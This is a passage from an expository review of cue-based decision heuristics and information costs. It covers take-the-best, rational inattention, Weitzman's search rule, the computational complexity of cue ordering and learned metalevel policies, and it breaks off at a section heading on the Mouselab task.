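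Cumulative dominance is a weaker condition that depends on the order of the weights but not on their size. To test for it, a person goes through the cues from the largest weight to the smallest, adding 1 for each cue that favours A and subtracting 1 for each that favours B. If the running total never falls below zero and is above zero at least once, A cumulatively dominates B. Each cue that favours B then has its own earlier, weightier cue that favours A, so the linear rule must choose A.

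| Median share of pairs | Original numbers | Yes/no version |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance (or no difference on any cue) | 16% | 54% |
| Cumulative dominance (or no difference on any cue) | 62% | 89% |
| First discriminating cue agrees with the linear rule | 85% | 96% |

*"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2003) covers every case with three yes/no cues. The cues can take eight combinations of values, which make 28 different pairs. In 19 of these pairs, one option dominates the other. In eight of the other nine, the order of the weights is enough to determine the better option, and take-the-best chooses it. In the last pair, the weightiest cue favours one option and both other cues favour the other, which is also the only situation in which the car buyer would overrule the mechanic.

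If each combination is equally common, take-the-best therefore agrees with compensatory weights in 27 of the 28 pairs, or 96%. Tallying reaches 89%, because it ties on six pairs. But choosing the dominant option when there is one, and guessing otherwise, would already reach 84%. Hogarth and Karelaia found that when the cues predict the answer only with some error, take-the-best does not do much better than this strategy. Much of a rule's high accuracy on a whole data set may therefore come from pairs that nearly any sensible rule would get right.

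Şimşek's figures also limit the value of reading more cues. In the median yes/no data set, the linear rule and the one-cue rule chose differently in 4% of pairs, so their accuracy could differ by at most 4 percentage points. If a correct choice pays 1, a person who always read at least one more cue to follow the linear rule would lose on balance if each cue cost more than .04. The actual difference in accuracy was even smaller, since the one-cue rule was 99.6% as accurate as the linear rule in the median data set. However, it was only 79% as accurate in the worst yes/no data set, and 51% as accurate in the worst data set with the original numbers. The linear rule itself chose correctly in an average of only 74% of pairs in the yes/no version.

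The number of available cues also matters. Telling $N$ objects apart takes at least $\log_2 N$ yes/no cues, and Gigerenzer and colleagues call information scarce when there are no more cues than that. They report that when information is scarce and there are fewer than 1,000 objects, take-the-best is more accurate than tallying in most environments. But if a person could consult every possible cue with a validity above chance but below 1, tallying them would give the right answer every time. Reading more cues is therefore better when many are available and looking them up takes little time or effort. For the 83 German cities, $\log_2 N$ is 6.4, so the nine cues are slightly too many to count as scarce.

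### Redundant cues

The car buyer's advisers err independently, but real cues seldom do. If the taxi driver and the neighbour get their opinions from the same magazine, they will often be wrong about the same car, so their agreement will be weaker evidence against the mechanic.

Keep the accuracies at 80%, 75% and 70%, and let $q$ be the probability that the taxi driver and the neighbour are both right. They are both wrong with a probability of $q-.45$. If the mechanic still errs independently of both, the gain from being able to follow them when they both contradict the mechanic is

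$$.20\,q-.80\,(q-.45)=.36-.60\,q,$$

or zero if this is negative. With independent errors, $q$ is .525 and the gain is the .045 calculated above. The gain falls to zero when $q$ reaches .60, where the two are both wrong 15% of the time instead of 7.5%. This corresponds to a correlation of only about .38 between their errors. Between that point and a correlation of about .80, the buyer should stop after the mechanic at any positive price, even though each of the other opinions is as accurate as before. At still higher correlations, the neighbour is hardly ever right when the taxi driver is wrong. If the taxi driver contradicts the mechanic and the neighbour doesn't, the taxi driver is then more likely to be right than the other two, but acting on this gains at most .01.

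Dependence can also make further reading more valuable. If the taxi driver and the neighbour were never both wrong, $q$ would be .45 and the gain would double to .09. The buyer should then continue at any price below 1/15.

Gigerenzer and colleagues note that ranking cues by validity ignores such dependencies. An alternative is conditional validity, which measures a cue's accuracy given the cues already looked up. The difference matters most when one cue copies another. If the original doesn't discriminate, neither will the copy, but a person who uses take-the-best and doesn't know about the duplication will still pay to look it up. A decision maker who knows would exclude the copy.

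### When one error is worse than the other

When errors are unequal, it can be best to stop after one result of a cue and continue after the other. Exits in a fast-and-frugal tree work this way.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy. A scan is right 80% of the time, a blood test 75% and a questionnaire 70%, whether or not the patient is ill, and their errors are independent. Missing an illness causes a loss of 9 and a false alarm causes a loss of 1. The doctor should therefore treat the patient as ill whenever the odds of illness are above 1 to 9.

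A positive scan raises the odds to 4 to 1. Two negative results afterwards would lower them only to 4 to 7, still far above the limit, so the doctor should stop and treat. A negative scan lowers the odds to 1 to 4. Treatment would still be the better choice at that point, but a negative blood test would lower the odds to 1 to 12 and change the decision. Taking the blood test, and the questionnaire if the blood test is negative, reduces the expected loss from .80 to .515. This takes 1.65 further tests on average, so it is worthwhile if each test adds less than about .17 to the loss.

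The doctor therefore treats the patient after any positive result, and sends the patient home only if all three results are negative. This is a fast-and-frugal tree in which the scan and the blood test each have one exit. The heart-disease tree of Phillips and colleagues begins the same way, classifying a patient as high risk if the scan is abnormal. If false alarms cost 9 and missed illnesses cost 1, the exits are reversed, and the doctor stops and sends the patient home after any negative result.

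When the losses are equal, the scan's result doesn't affect whether the doctor should keep testing. The doctor should stop after the scan, as the car buyer does, if tests cost more than 1/30. If they cost less, the doctor should continue, and the best policy isn't a fast-and-frugal tree because its first cue has no exit.

### Partial attention

When each cue has a fixed fee, a person either reads it or doesn't. Economists have also studied decision makers who can give something partial attention. Whether they ignore anything completely depends on the form of the cost.

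Gabaix (2014), in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, considers a person choosing an action, such as how much to spend, that should depend on thousands of variables, from their own income to interest rates in Hungary. Let $x_i$ be how far variable $i$ is from its usual value, and $\mu_i$ how strongly it should affect the action. A fully attentive person would choose $\sum_i\mu_i x_i$. A less attentive person acts as if each deviation were $m_i x_i$, where $m_i$ is their attention to variable $i$, between 0 and 1. If $m_i=0$, they assume the variable has its usual value.

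The person chooses the levels of attention before seeing the deviations. If the variables are uncorrelated and the loss grows with the square of the error, the best level for each variable minimises

$$\tfrac12\,s_i\,(1-m_i)^2+\kappa\,m_i^{\alpha},\qquad s_i=\mu_i^2\sigma_i^2,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the typical size of the deviation and $\kappa$ sets the cost of attention. The quantity $s_i$ measures how much the variable matters, since it is large if the variable moves a lot and ought to have a strong effect. The exponent $\alpha$ determines the form of the cost:

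- **Fixed cost ($\alpha=0$).** The person pays $\kappa$ for any attention at all. Attention is 1 if $s_i$ is at least $2\kappa$, and 0 otherwise.
- **Linear cost ($\alpha=1$).** Attention is $1-\kappa/s_i$, or 0 if this is negative.
- **Quadratic cost ($\alpha=2$).** Attention is $s_i/(s_i+2\kappa)$, which is never 0 for a variable that matters at all.

Linear and quadratic costs differ in the cost of the first bit of attention. Under a quadratic cost, the first bit costs almost nothing, so it is always worthwhile. Under a linear cost, it costs as much as any other bit, which is more than the benefit it brings for an unimportant variable. Gabaix shows that attention is exactly zero for some variables only if the cost function's exponent $\alpha$ is 1 or less, and changes smoothly with importance only if $\alpha$ is 1 or more, so only a linear cost gives both properties.

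It also means that at most $\sum_i s_i/\kappa$ variables can receive any attention. This resembles the bound that Hay and colleagues proved on the number of computations, since both limit the amount of information used by the stakes divided by the cost. But because the person in Gabaix's model sets the levels of attention in advance, the model can only represent cues being excluded from the start. It cannot represent someone who reads a second cue because the first was inconclusive.

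A group can also appear to pay partial attention when each member pays either full attention or none. Gabaix cites a finding by Chetty, Looney and Kroft that shoppers react to a tax as if they noticed 35% of it. Each shopper might be taking 35% of the tax into account, or 35% of shoppers might be taking all of it into account while the rest ignore it. Gabaix proves that when people have different fixed costs of attention, their average behaviour can match that of one person whose attention varies smoothly. We therefore can't tell from averages which form of cost individuals face.

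### Rational inattention

In the theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims proposed in 2003, nobody supplies a list of cues. The person can obtain any kind of evidence about the world, however vague or specific, and pays according to how much uncertainty it removes. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. For a belief that gives the possible states of the world probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is

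$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when the person is certain of the state and largest when all the states are equally likely. *Rational Inattention Lecture 2* (Dean, 2022) defines the cost of information as $\lambda$ times the expected fall in entropy, where $\lambda$ is the cost per unit of that fall.

Gabaix points out that this cost, in its pure form, doesn't make a person ignore minor variables. In the spending problem, the person reacts too weakly to every variable, by the same proportion. This happens because the best action depends only on the total $\sum_i\mu_i x_i$, and the person can get a noisy signal about this total without examining its parts. That signal carries some information about every variable, including Hungarian interest rates.

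If the person must learn about each variable separately, the zeros return. Suppose the variables and the signals are normally distributed. An entropy cost for each variable then leads to an average response of $1-\lambda/s_i$, or zero if this is negative. This is the same as under Gabaix's linear cost, and it follows from a result in the appendix to Gabaix's article. The table compares the levels of attention for three variables when $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ are both 1:

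| Form of cost | $s=4$ | $s=1.5$ | $s=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear | .75 | .33 | 0 |
| Quadratic | .67 | .43 | .20 |
| Entropy, each variable separately | .75 | .33 | 0 |
| Entropy, one signal about the total | .83 | .83 | .83 |

Whether a person ignores a variable completely thus depends on how information is packaged as well as on the formula for its cost. Separate facts about cities or separate medical tests resemble the fourth row more than the fifth. Zero attention can also occur when one person has several actions to choose. Dean describes how the person then combines the variables into independent signals and divides attention among them, giving some signals none.

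### Options that nobody considers

Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) show in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* that entropy costs can also lead a rationally inattentive person to consider only some of the available options, known as a consideration set, and never choose the rest. This is surprising at first, because the entropy cost of a little information is close to zero.

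When the car buyer starts at even odds, a slight shift in belief hardly reduces entropy, so it costs little, but it already improves the choice. With a payoff of 1 for the right car, the buyer's optimal accuracy is $e^{1/\lambda}/(1+e^{1/\lambda})$. This is 73% when $\lambda$ is 1 and 62% when $\lambda$ is 2, and it stays above 50% however high $\lambda$ is. A buyer who faces a fixed fee, by contrast, guesses once the mechanic's opinion costs more than .30.

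A buyer who starts out favouring one car may buy no information. When $\lambda$ is 1, it isn't worth buying information to become more than 73% sure of either car, so a buyer who starts out 80% sure of one car takes it without learning anything. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) describes the same pattern for a wider family of costs, and finds that the less likely option stops being chosen sooner when attention is more expensive.

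The general condition comes from a formula that Matějka and McKay derived. Under an entropy cost, the probability of choosing option $a$ in state $\omega$ is

$$P(a\mid\omega)=\frac{P(a)\,e^{u(a,\omega)/\lambda}}{\sum_c P(c)\,e^{u(c,\omega)/\lambda}},$$

where $u(a,\omega)$ is the option's payoff in that state and $P(a)$ is the overall probability of choosing it, averaged over all states. Without the factors $P(a)$ and $P(c)$, this would be the standard logit model of choice, in which every option has some chance. With them, an option whose $P(a)$ is zero has no chance in any state, even a state in which it would be the best.

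The formula by itself doesn't determine which options have a $P(a)$ of zero, because many different consideration sets satisfy it. Caplin and colleagues supply the missing condition. With $\mu(\omega)$ as the prior probability of each state, every option must satisfy

$$\sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,\frac{e^{u(a,\omega)/\lambda}}{\sum_c P(c)\,e^{u(c,\omega)/\lambda}}\le 1,$$

with equality for every option that the person sometimes chooses. The left-hand side measures the benefit of choosing option $a$ slightly more often. If it is below 1 for an option that the person never chooses, starting to choose it would make the person worse off.

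Dean applies this to a person looking for the one good option in a set, where the good one pays 1 and the others 0. Suppose there are four options, with prior probabilities of .40, .30, .20 and .10 of being the good one. Dean's formulas give these overall probabilities of choosing each:

| $\lambda$ | Prior .40 | Prior .30 | Prior .20 | Prior .10 | Probability of picking the good option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
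| 0.5 | 49% | 33% | 17% | 0.6% | 71% |
| 1 | 64% | 33% | 3% | 0 | 52% |
| 2 | 79% | 21% | 0 | 0 | 44% |
| 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |

As information becomes more expensive, the person rules out options one at a time, starting with the one least likely to be good. When $\lambda$ is 1, the person chooses an option only after becoming 52% sure that it is the good one. If an option starts with a 10% chance of being the good one, a little information can't raise that to 52%, and enough information to do so costs more than it is worth. The person therefore learns nothing about that option's quality, just as the car buyer wouldn't buy an opinion that couldn't change the choice.

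In simple problems like this one, a person can compile the consideration set by ranking the options individually. Caplin and colleagues show that in richer problems, whether an option belongs in the set can depend on which others are available. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) proves that, however costly information is, the person never needs to consider more options than there are possible states. With two possible states, two options are enough even if a hundred are available. This holds for any cost function that, like the entropy cost, equals the expected fall in some measure of uncertainty.

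*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) contrasts rational inattention with another explanation for neglected options, a model by Manzini and Mariotti in which a person notices each option with a fixed probability, whatever else is on offer. Under rational inattention, a new option or a higher cost of information can change which existing options the person considers. *Discrete choice in marketing through the lens of rational inattention* (2023) extends this to product attributes, so that the range of products on offer also affects which attributes shoppers ignore.

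Entropy costs do not always produce choice probabilities of exactly zero. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, modifies the theory so that a person is also unsure which option has which characteristics. Every characteristic present in the environment then has some chance of being chosen, if only by mistake.

The entropy formula has also failed a laboratory test. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2023) found that people adjusted their attention to incentives, as the theory predicts, but not in the way that a cost proportional to entropy implies. A more flexible cost, which allows some states to be harder to tell apart than others, fitted their data best.

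Without assuming any formula, one can test whether people weigh information against its cost. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, compare one person's behaviour in two problems. Both problems have two equally likely states and two actions, each of which pays only in its own state. In the first problem, one action pays 10 and the other pays 20, and the person chooses correctly two thirds of the time. In the second, both pay 10, and the person chooses correctly three quarters of the time, so the person learns more where less is at stake.

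The person earns an average of 10 in the first problem and 7.5 in the second, for a total of 17.5. If the person had used the more accurate information in the first problem and the less accurate in the second, the total would have been 17.9. The total cost of information would have been the same, whatever each kind costs, so no cost function, with or without exact zeros, can make the observed behaviour optimal.

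## In what order should cues be looked up, and can the best policy be computed?

When a person stops searching at the first cue that discriminates between the options, the order of the cues determines how often they are right and how many cues they look up. If the cues are independent, they can find the best order by scoring each cue and sorting by score.

### A score for each cue

Suppose a correct answer pays 1, and a person without any information would guess. Cue $i$ has validity $v_i$, discrimination rate $d_i$ and cost $c_i$, and the first two don't depend on whether earlier cues discriminated. With probability $d_i$ the cue discriminates, the person follows it, and the probability of being right rises from 1/2 to $v_i$. The expected net gain from looking it up is therefore

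$$g_i=d_i\left(v_i-\tfrac12\right)-c_i.$$

With probability $1-d_i$ the cue doesn't discriminate, and the person goes on to the next one.

Now take two cues, A and B, that are next to each other in the order. Swapping them changes nothing for the cues before them. It changes nothing for the cues after them either, because the person gets past both with probability $(1-d_A)(1-d_B)$ in either order. The gains from the two cues are

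$$\text{A first: } g_A+(1-d_A)\,g_B,\qquad \text{B first: } g_B+(1-d_B)\,g_A.$$

A should come first if $d_B\,g_A>d_A\,g_B$. Dividing both sides by $d_A d_B$ gives a comparison between two numbers, each of which depends on one cue only:

$$z_i=\frac{g_i}{d_i}=\left(v_i-\tfrac12\right)-\frac{c_i}{d_i}.$$

If the cues aren't sorted from the highest $z_i$ to the lowest, the person can gain by swapping two neighbouring cues, so the sorted order is best. Cues with a negative $z_i$ come last, and the person should drop them because they cost more than they add.

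The term $c_i/d_i$ is the average cost of getting one discriminating result from the cue. A cue that discriminates on 10% of pairs must be looked up for ten pairs, on average, to decide one of them. When lookups are free, this term is zero, and sorting cues by $v_i-\frac12$ gives take-the-best's validity order.

Suppose cue X has a validity of .90 and discriminates on 10% of pairs, while cue Y has a validity of .75 and discriminates on 50%. If each cue costs $c$ to look up, their scores are $.40-10c$ and $.25-2c$, which are equal when $c$ is .01875.

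| Cost per cue | Best policy | Probability of a correct choice | Mean number of lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below .01875 | X, then Y if X does not discriminate | .6525 | 1.9 |
| .01875 to .04 | Y, then X if Y does not discriminate | .645 | 1.5 |
| .04 to .125 | Only Y | .625 | 1 |
| Above .125 | Guess | .50 | 0 |

Starting with X adds .0075 to the probability of being right but takes 0.4 more lookups, which is a good exchange only below .01875.

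The derivation assumes that the person stops at the first discriminating cue. This assumption is harmless here if the two cues err independently. Y can then never overturn X. X can overturn Y, but looking up X after Y has discriminated is worth only .015, which is less than the lookup cost whenever Y is the better cue to look up first. With other cues, continuing the search after one discriminates can be worthwhile, as it is for the car buyer when opinions are cheap.

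In the German-cities task, even a tiny lookup cost would move the most valid cue, national capital, from first place, because it so rarely discriminates. If the nine cues were independent, the exposition cue should come before the capital cue once a lookup costs more than about .0024. At a cost of .01, the capital cue would be seventh and the East Germany cue would not be looked up at all. At .02, the capital and industrial-belt cues would not be looked up either.

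### Weitzman's rule for searching among options

The same score appears in an economic problem from Weitzman's (1979) *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. A searcher, Pandora, faces several closed boxes. Each contains an unknown reward, independent of the others, and opening box $i$ costs $c_i$. Pandora can stop at any time and keep the best reward found so far.

Weitzman gave each box a reservation price $z_i$. This is the sure reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between keeping it and opening the box for a chance of something better. If opening a box takes no time, it satisfies

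$$c_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(x_i-z_i,\,0)\big],$$

where $x_i$ is the reward in the box. Pandora should always open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

The resulting order can start with an option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either or both of two substitute technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with a probability of .2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, developing only alpha is worth 55.5 and developing only omega is worth 19.7. Yet the company should start with omega, which gives an expected value of 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. Starting with omega is better because the company can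 skip alpha if omega succeeds and can still develop alpha if omega fails.

For a box that contains a reward $R$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, the reservation price is $R-c/p$. Setting $R=v-\frac12$ and $p=d$ gives the score for cues. When lookups are free, cue X resembles omega because it rarely discriminates between the cities but is very accurate when it does. The parallel also holds when only one lookup is possible. The company should then choose alpha, and the person comparing cities should choose Y, which is worth .125 on its own, compared with .04 for X.

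The two problems differ once search can continue after a success. Pandora can keep the best reward she has found whatever the next box contains, but a cue that favours Hamburg is evidence that a later cue can weaken or overturn, so the person has to combine the results. Cues are also related because they all bear on the same question. Weitzman warned that if rewards are correlated, the best strategy could be very complicated, because each opened box would change what the searcher expects from the others.

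Pandora must also open a box before taking its contents. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops this requirement and finds that both the order of inspection and the stopping rule can change. This explains the three-option example by Hay and colleagues, in which the best option to inspect first depended on the known payoff of the third. The first two options have reservation prices of 1.10 and 1.35, so Weitzman's rule would always start with the second. But the person may take the second option without inspecting it, and when the third option's payoff is zero, inspecting the first is better.

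### How well validity order predicts new cases

Real cues are not independent, so validity order is usually not the best order even when lookups are free. Todd and Dieckmann, in *Heuristics for Ordering Cue Search in Decision Making*, tried all 362,880 orders of the nine city cues. Stopping at the first discriminating cue gave the right answer in 62% to 75.8% of pairs, depending on the order, with an average of 70%. Validity order reached 74.2%, and 7,421 orders did better.

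These figures come from applying each order to the same cities that determined the validities. Gigerenzer and colleagues report a simulation that tested orders on new cities. It divided the 83 cities at random into a training half and a test half, each with about 800 pairs, and repeated this 100 times. Five methods each produced an order from the training half:

- **Validity** ranks cues as take-the-best does.
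- **Optimal order** is the one with the highest accuracy on the training half, out of all possible orders.
- **Conditional validity** takes account of the cues already looked up.
- **Kendall's τ** ranks cues by a rank correlation.
- **Success** ranks cues by how often they would give the right answer, counting guesses when they don't discriminate.

Validity order was nearly as accurate as the optimal order on the training half and more accurate on the test half. The optimal order was chosen from 362,880 orders using only about 800 pairs, so part of its lead in training came from chance patterns that the test cities don't share. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that conditional validity overfits in the same way, while Kendall's τ and success use too little of the information in the training data. They think validity order does well because highly valid cues tend to remain highly valid in other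 samples of cities.

The simulation compared the orders only on accuracy, so we cannot tell from it which is best when lookups are costly. Todd and Dieckmann's figures allow a rough comparison. Validity order used 4.23 cues per decision and the average order used 3.34, so the extra 4.2 percentage points of accuracy required 0.89 more cues. If each cue costs more than about .047, a person would do better with a random order.

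Calculating the validities takes work too. With nine cues and 3,403 pairs, it would take 30,627 checks, and the person doing it would already need to know the populations. Todd and Dieckmann simulated people who learn an order while making decisions and getting feedback. In the simplest version, the person moves a cue up one place after it gives a right answer and down one place after a wrong one. After 100 decisions, the learned orders gave the right answer in 71.4% of pairs and used 3.13 cues, on average. This is 2.8 percentage points less accurate than true validity order but takes 1.1 fewer lookups, so the learned order is better if a cue costs more than about .025.

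All the learning methods, even one that tracked validity directly, led to orders that favoured cues with high discrimination rates. A cue that rarely discriminates gives the learner few chances to find out how accurate it is, and once it falls to the end of the list, the learner seldom looks it up. The simulated learners therefore moved towards orders that require fewer lookups, without taking any information cost into account.

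### Why the best policy is hard to compute

A person can find the best order for nine cues by trying every order. With 20 cues there are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders. The full policy, which can choose each cue based on earlier results, involves $4^{20}$ belief states, or about a trillion. Could a better method avoid this enumeration?

There is almost certainly no efficient method that always finds the best cue order. In *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, Schmitt and Martignon (2006) proved that deciding whether some order makes at most $k$ errors on a given list of pairs is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. If a method always solved it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, then every problem whose solutions are easy to check could be solved in polynomial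 time. This possibility is called P = NP, and few computer scientists believe it. Unless it is true, no polynomial-time method can even guarantee an order whose number of errors is within a constant factor of the minimum, however large the constant.

The proof also limits how efficiently a good cue order can be learned from examples. Schmitt and Martignon show that the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of cues, so a modest amount of data is enough. But under an assumption similar to P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can reliably turn those examples into a nearly optimal order.

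Validity order can miss a perfect solution that a slightly better method would find. In Schmitt and Martignon, in *On the Accuracy of Bounded Rationality*, the example has three cues and four pairs:

| Smaller object | Larger object | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 010 | no difference | right | wrong |
| 010 | 100 | right | wrong | no difference |
| 010 | 101 | right | wrong | right |
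| 100 | 111 | no difference | right | right |

The validities are 1, 1/2 and 2/3, so take-the-best uses the order 1, 3, 2 and gets the first pair wrong. But cue 2 is wrong only on pairs that cue 1 settles, so the order 1, 2, 3 makes no errors. A greedy method finds this order by choosing the cue with the fewest errors, deleting the pairs that cue settles, and repeating with the remaining pairs. It always finds an order with no errors if there is one. Otherwise, its order makes at most $n$ times the minimum number of errors, where $n$ is the number of cues. These guarantees apply only to the pairs used to choose the order, not to new ones. Conditional validity uses the same idea, and it overfitted the German cities.

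Choosing each lookup based on earlier results is harder still. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of a robot that can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, or not dig at all. It has five hours for tests, which take two hours for gold, two for copper and three for silver. The best policy is to test for silver first, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there isn't. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best first test in problems of this kind is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. This holds even when each option has at most one test and can only be worth −1, 0 or 1. Part of the difficulty is that the robot has to decide which tests to fit into the available time, as in the knapsack problem.

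In another of their examples, a robot faces a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It gains 2 by descending a staircase and 1 by jumping a hole, but a wrong guess destroys it, so it must be certain before it moves. It can check three things:

1. Whether it is inside a building. "Yes" means a staircase, but even at a staircase the answer is "yes" only half the time.
2. Whether a dropped object makes a sound. "Yes" rules out a canyon, and "no" rules out a staircase.
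3. Whether it can walk around the gap. "Yes" rules out a canyon, and "no" rules out nothing.

If the robot has time for only one check, it should make the first, since neither of the others can identify the gap alone. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping the object, then make the first check after a "yes" and the third after a "no". This policy is worth 5/12, while starting with either of the other checks gives at most 1/3. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that problems of this type are PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time, and researchers think some of them are much harder than any in NP.

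These results concern only the worst cases, so many particular problems may be easy. For example, it is easy to sort independent cues by a score. Conitzer and Sandholm's theorems also cover only a fixed budget of tests. They left for future research the case in which each test has a cost.

### One-step search and cues that matter only jointly

The simplest approximation is the one-step search described earlier. *Learning to select computations* notes that this search is optimal when each further computation improves the decision by less than the one before. It stops too early when returns increase.

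In an extreme case of this failure, a prize is behind the left door if two hidden coins show the same face and behind the right door if they differ. Seeing one coin leaves the odds even, so its one-step value is zero. Seeing both raises the probability of finding the prize from .50 to 1. A person should therefore pay to see both coins if each costs less than .25 of the prize's value, but someone using one-step search would guess without looking at either coin at any positive price.

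### Greedy selection and diminishing returns

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identified a condition under which choosing one step at a time is reliable. Let $\psi$ be the results seen so far, and let $\Delta(e\mid\psi)$ be the expected gain from looking up item $e$ next. A problem is adaptive submodular if

$$\Delta(e\mid\psi)\ge\Delta(e\mid\psi')\quad\text{whenever }\psi'\text{ contains all the results in }\psi,$$

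that is, if an item never becomes more useful as other results come in. For example, someone may be placing sensors that sometimes fail, and learns after each placement whether the sensor works. A further sensor adds less coverage when more working sensors are already in place, because their areas overlap.

If a problem has this property and no lookup reduces the expected benefit, a greedy policy, which takes the item with the largest expected gain each time, achieves at least $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of the benefit of the best policy with the same budget of $k$ items. Golovin and Krause state that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more in general. Without the property, the largest share of the benefit that any such method can guarantee shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the number of items.

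The quality of a decision often doesn't have diminishing returns. The second coin is worth nothing before the person has seen the first and .50 afterwards. Golovin and Krause prove that the total probability of the hypotheses a lookup rules out does have diminishing returns. The first coin rules out half of the four combinations and the second rules out another quarter, so a greedy policy that maximizes this probability would look at both. But it would value a third coin, unrelated to the prize, just as highly as the first two. The guarantee thus requires a goal other than decision quality, which may lead the person to pay for facts that are irrelevant to the choice.

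The 63% also refers to the benefit before lookup costs are subtracted. If the best policy has a benefit of .50 and lookup costs of .40, its net gain is .10. A policy with the same costs and 63% of that benefit has a net loss of .085.

Another goal is to reach a fixed level of benefit, such as a required degree of certainty, at the lowest cost. Golovin and Krause claimed that the greedy policy's expected cost is at most $(1+\ln Q)^2$ times the minimum, where $Q$ is the required level. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) refutes this with an example in which $Q$ is 1. The claimed bound then equals 1, which would make the greedy policy optimal, but the policy's expected cost is at least 1.3 times the minimum. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) proves a weaker guarantee, that the greedy policy's expected cost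 is at most a constant multiple of $\ln(Q/\eta)$ times the minimum, where $\eta$ is the smallest amount by which a policy can fall short of the target.

### Learning a policy from simulations

*Learning to select computations* takes a different approach, called Bayesian metalevel policy search. It starts from the fact that the benefit of looking up a cue and then continuing optimally, before costs, lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. It is at least the one-step value and at most the value of perfect information. The method estimates the value of each computation $c$ in belief state $b$ as a weighted mixture:

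$$\widehat{\text{VOC}}(c,b)=w_1\text{VOI}_1(c,b)+w_2\text{VPI}(b)+w_3\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}(c,b)-w_4\,\text{cost}(c).$$

- $\text{VOI}_1$ is the one-step value.
- $\text{VPI}$ is the value of knowing everything. It is the same for all computations, so it can show that further search is worthwhile but not where to search.
- $\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}$ is the value of knowing everything about the quantities relevant to this particular computation.
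- The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ add up to 1. The weight $w_4$ is at least 1, which allows for the cost of later computations.

The policy performs the computation with the highest estimate and stops when no estimate is positive. In the coin problem, setting $w_2=1$ and $w_4=2$ gives an estimate of $.50-2c$ for the first coin, where $c$ is now the price of a coin. The estimate is positive exactly when the price is below .25, so the policy buys both coins when it should.

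A computer runs the policy on many simulated problems and adjusts the weights with Bayesian optimisation, a technique for finding good settings in few trials. Only three numbers need to be found, so this is much easier than solving the Bellman equation.

In the first test, the policy predicted which of two outcomes was more likely, and could first look up as many as 29 pieces of evidence. It never performed more than 5.2% below the optimum. At lookup costs where the best policy looked up more than one piece of evidence, the tested policy did between 7% and 36% better than one-step search.

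In the same test, the one-step approximation could replace the elaborate calculation except when information cost little. When each piece of evidence cost .001, the formula that best fitted the true values gave perfect information a weight of .76 and the one-step value a weight of .46. When each piece cost .1, the weights were 0 and 1, and the one-step value minus the cost matched the true value exactly.

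The second test involved choosing among two to five options after simulating their payoffs. The third involved planning a path through a branching tree in which the rewards were hidden. The average scores, after costs, were:

| Method | Choosing among options | Planning, all tree sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | .660 | not computed |
| Bayesian metalevel policy search | .654 | .392 |
| One-step search | .60 | .307 |
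| Computing as much as possible | .20 | −1.740 |

Computing the optimal policy was feasible only for the two smallest tree sizes, where the learnt policy reached 98.4% of the optimum. For larger trees, it would have taken more than six hours. A method that solves a smaller problem for each option separately did slightly better than the learnt policy in the second test (.656), but a version adapted to planning did worse in the third (.368).

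Choosing what to compute also takes time, which could cancel the benefit. The last test simulated an emergency manager with 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty was 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that was badly hit. Each weather simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours, while choosing the next simulation took a few milliseconds. Even when the researchers counted each choice as 3.6 seconds, the manager had time for at most one fewer simulation and still made better decisions than by dividing the simulations equally among the cities. However, equal division is a weak baseline, and the test excluded the time spent finding the weights.

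The method uses the value of perfect information, and the time needed to calculate this exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities, so larger problems need an approximation here too. The method also requires an accurate model of what each computation costs and how it changes beliefs, and Simon doubted that real decision makers have this knowledge.

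## Do policies computed from a cost of information match known heuristics?

In one well-studied laboratory task, policies computed from a cost of information partly match known heuristics. Researchers gave a computer the task and a cost for each piece of information, but no list of heuristics. The resulting policies included some strategies that psychologists already knew and some that were new, and people used both kinds.

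The evidence comes mainly from *An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice* (Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths, 2017) and a much larger study by an overlapping team, *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022), a preprint whose journal version is *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024). Both teams call a strategy resource-rational if it achieves the best available balance between decision quality and the cost of the thinking and information used.

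### The Mouselab task

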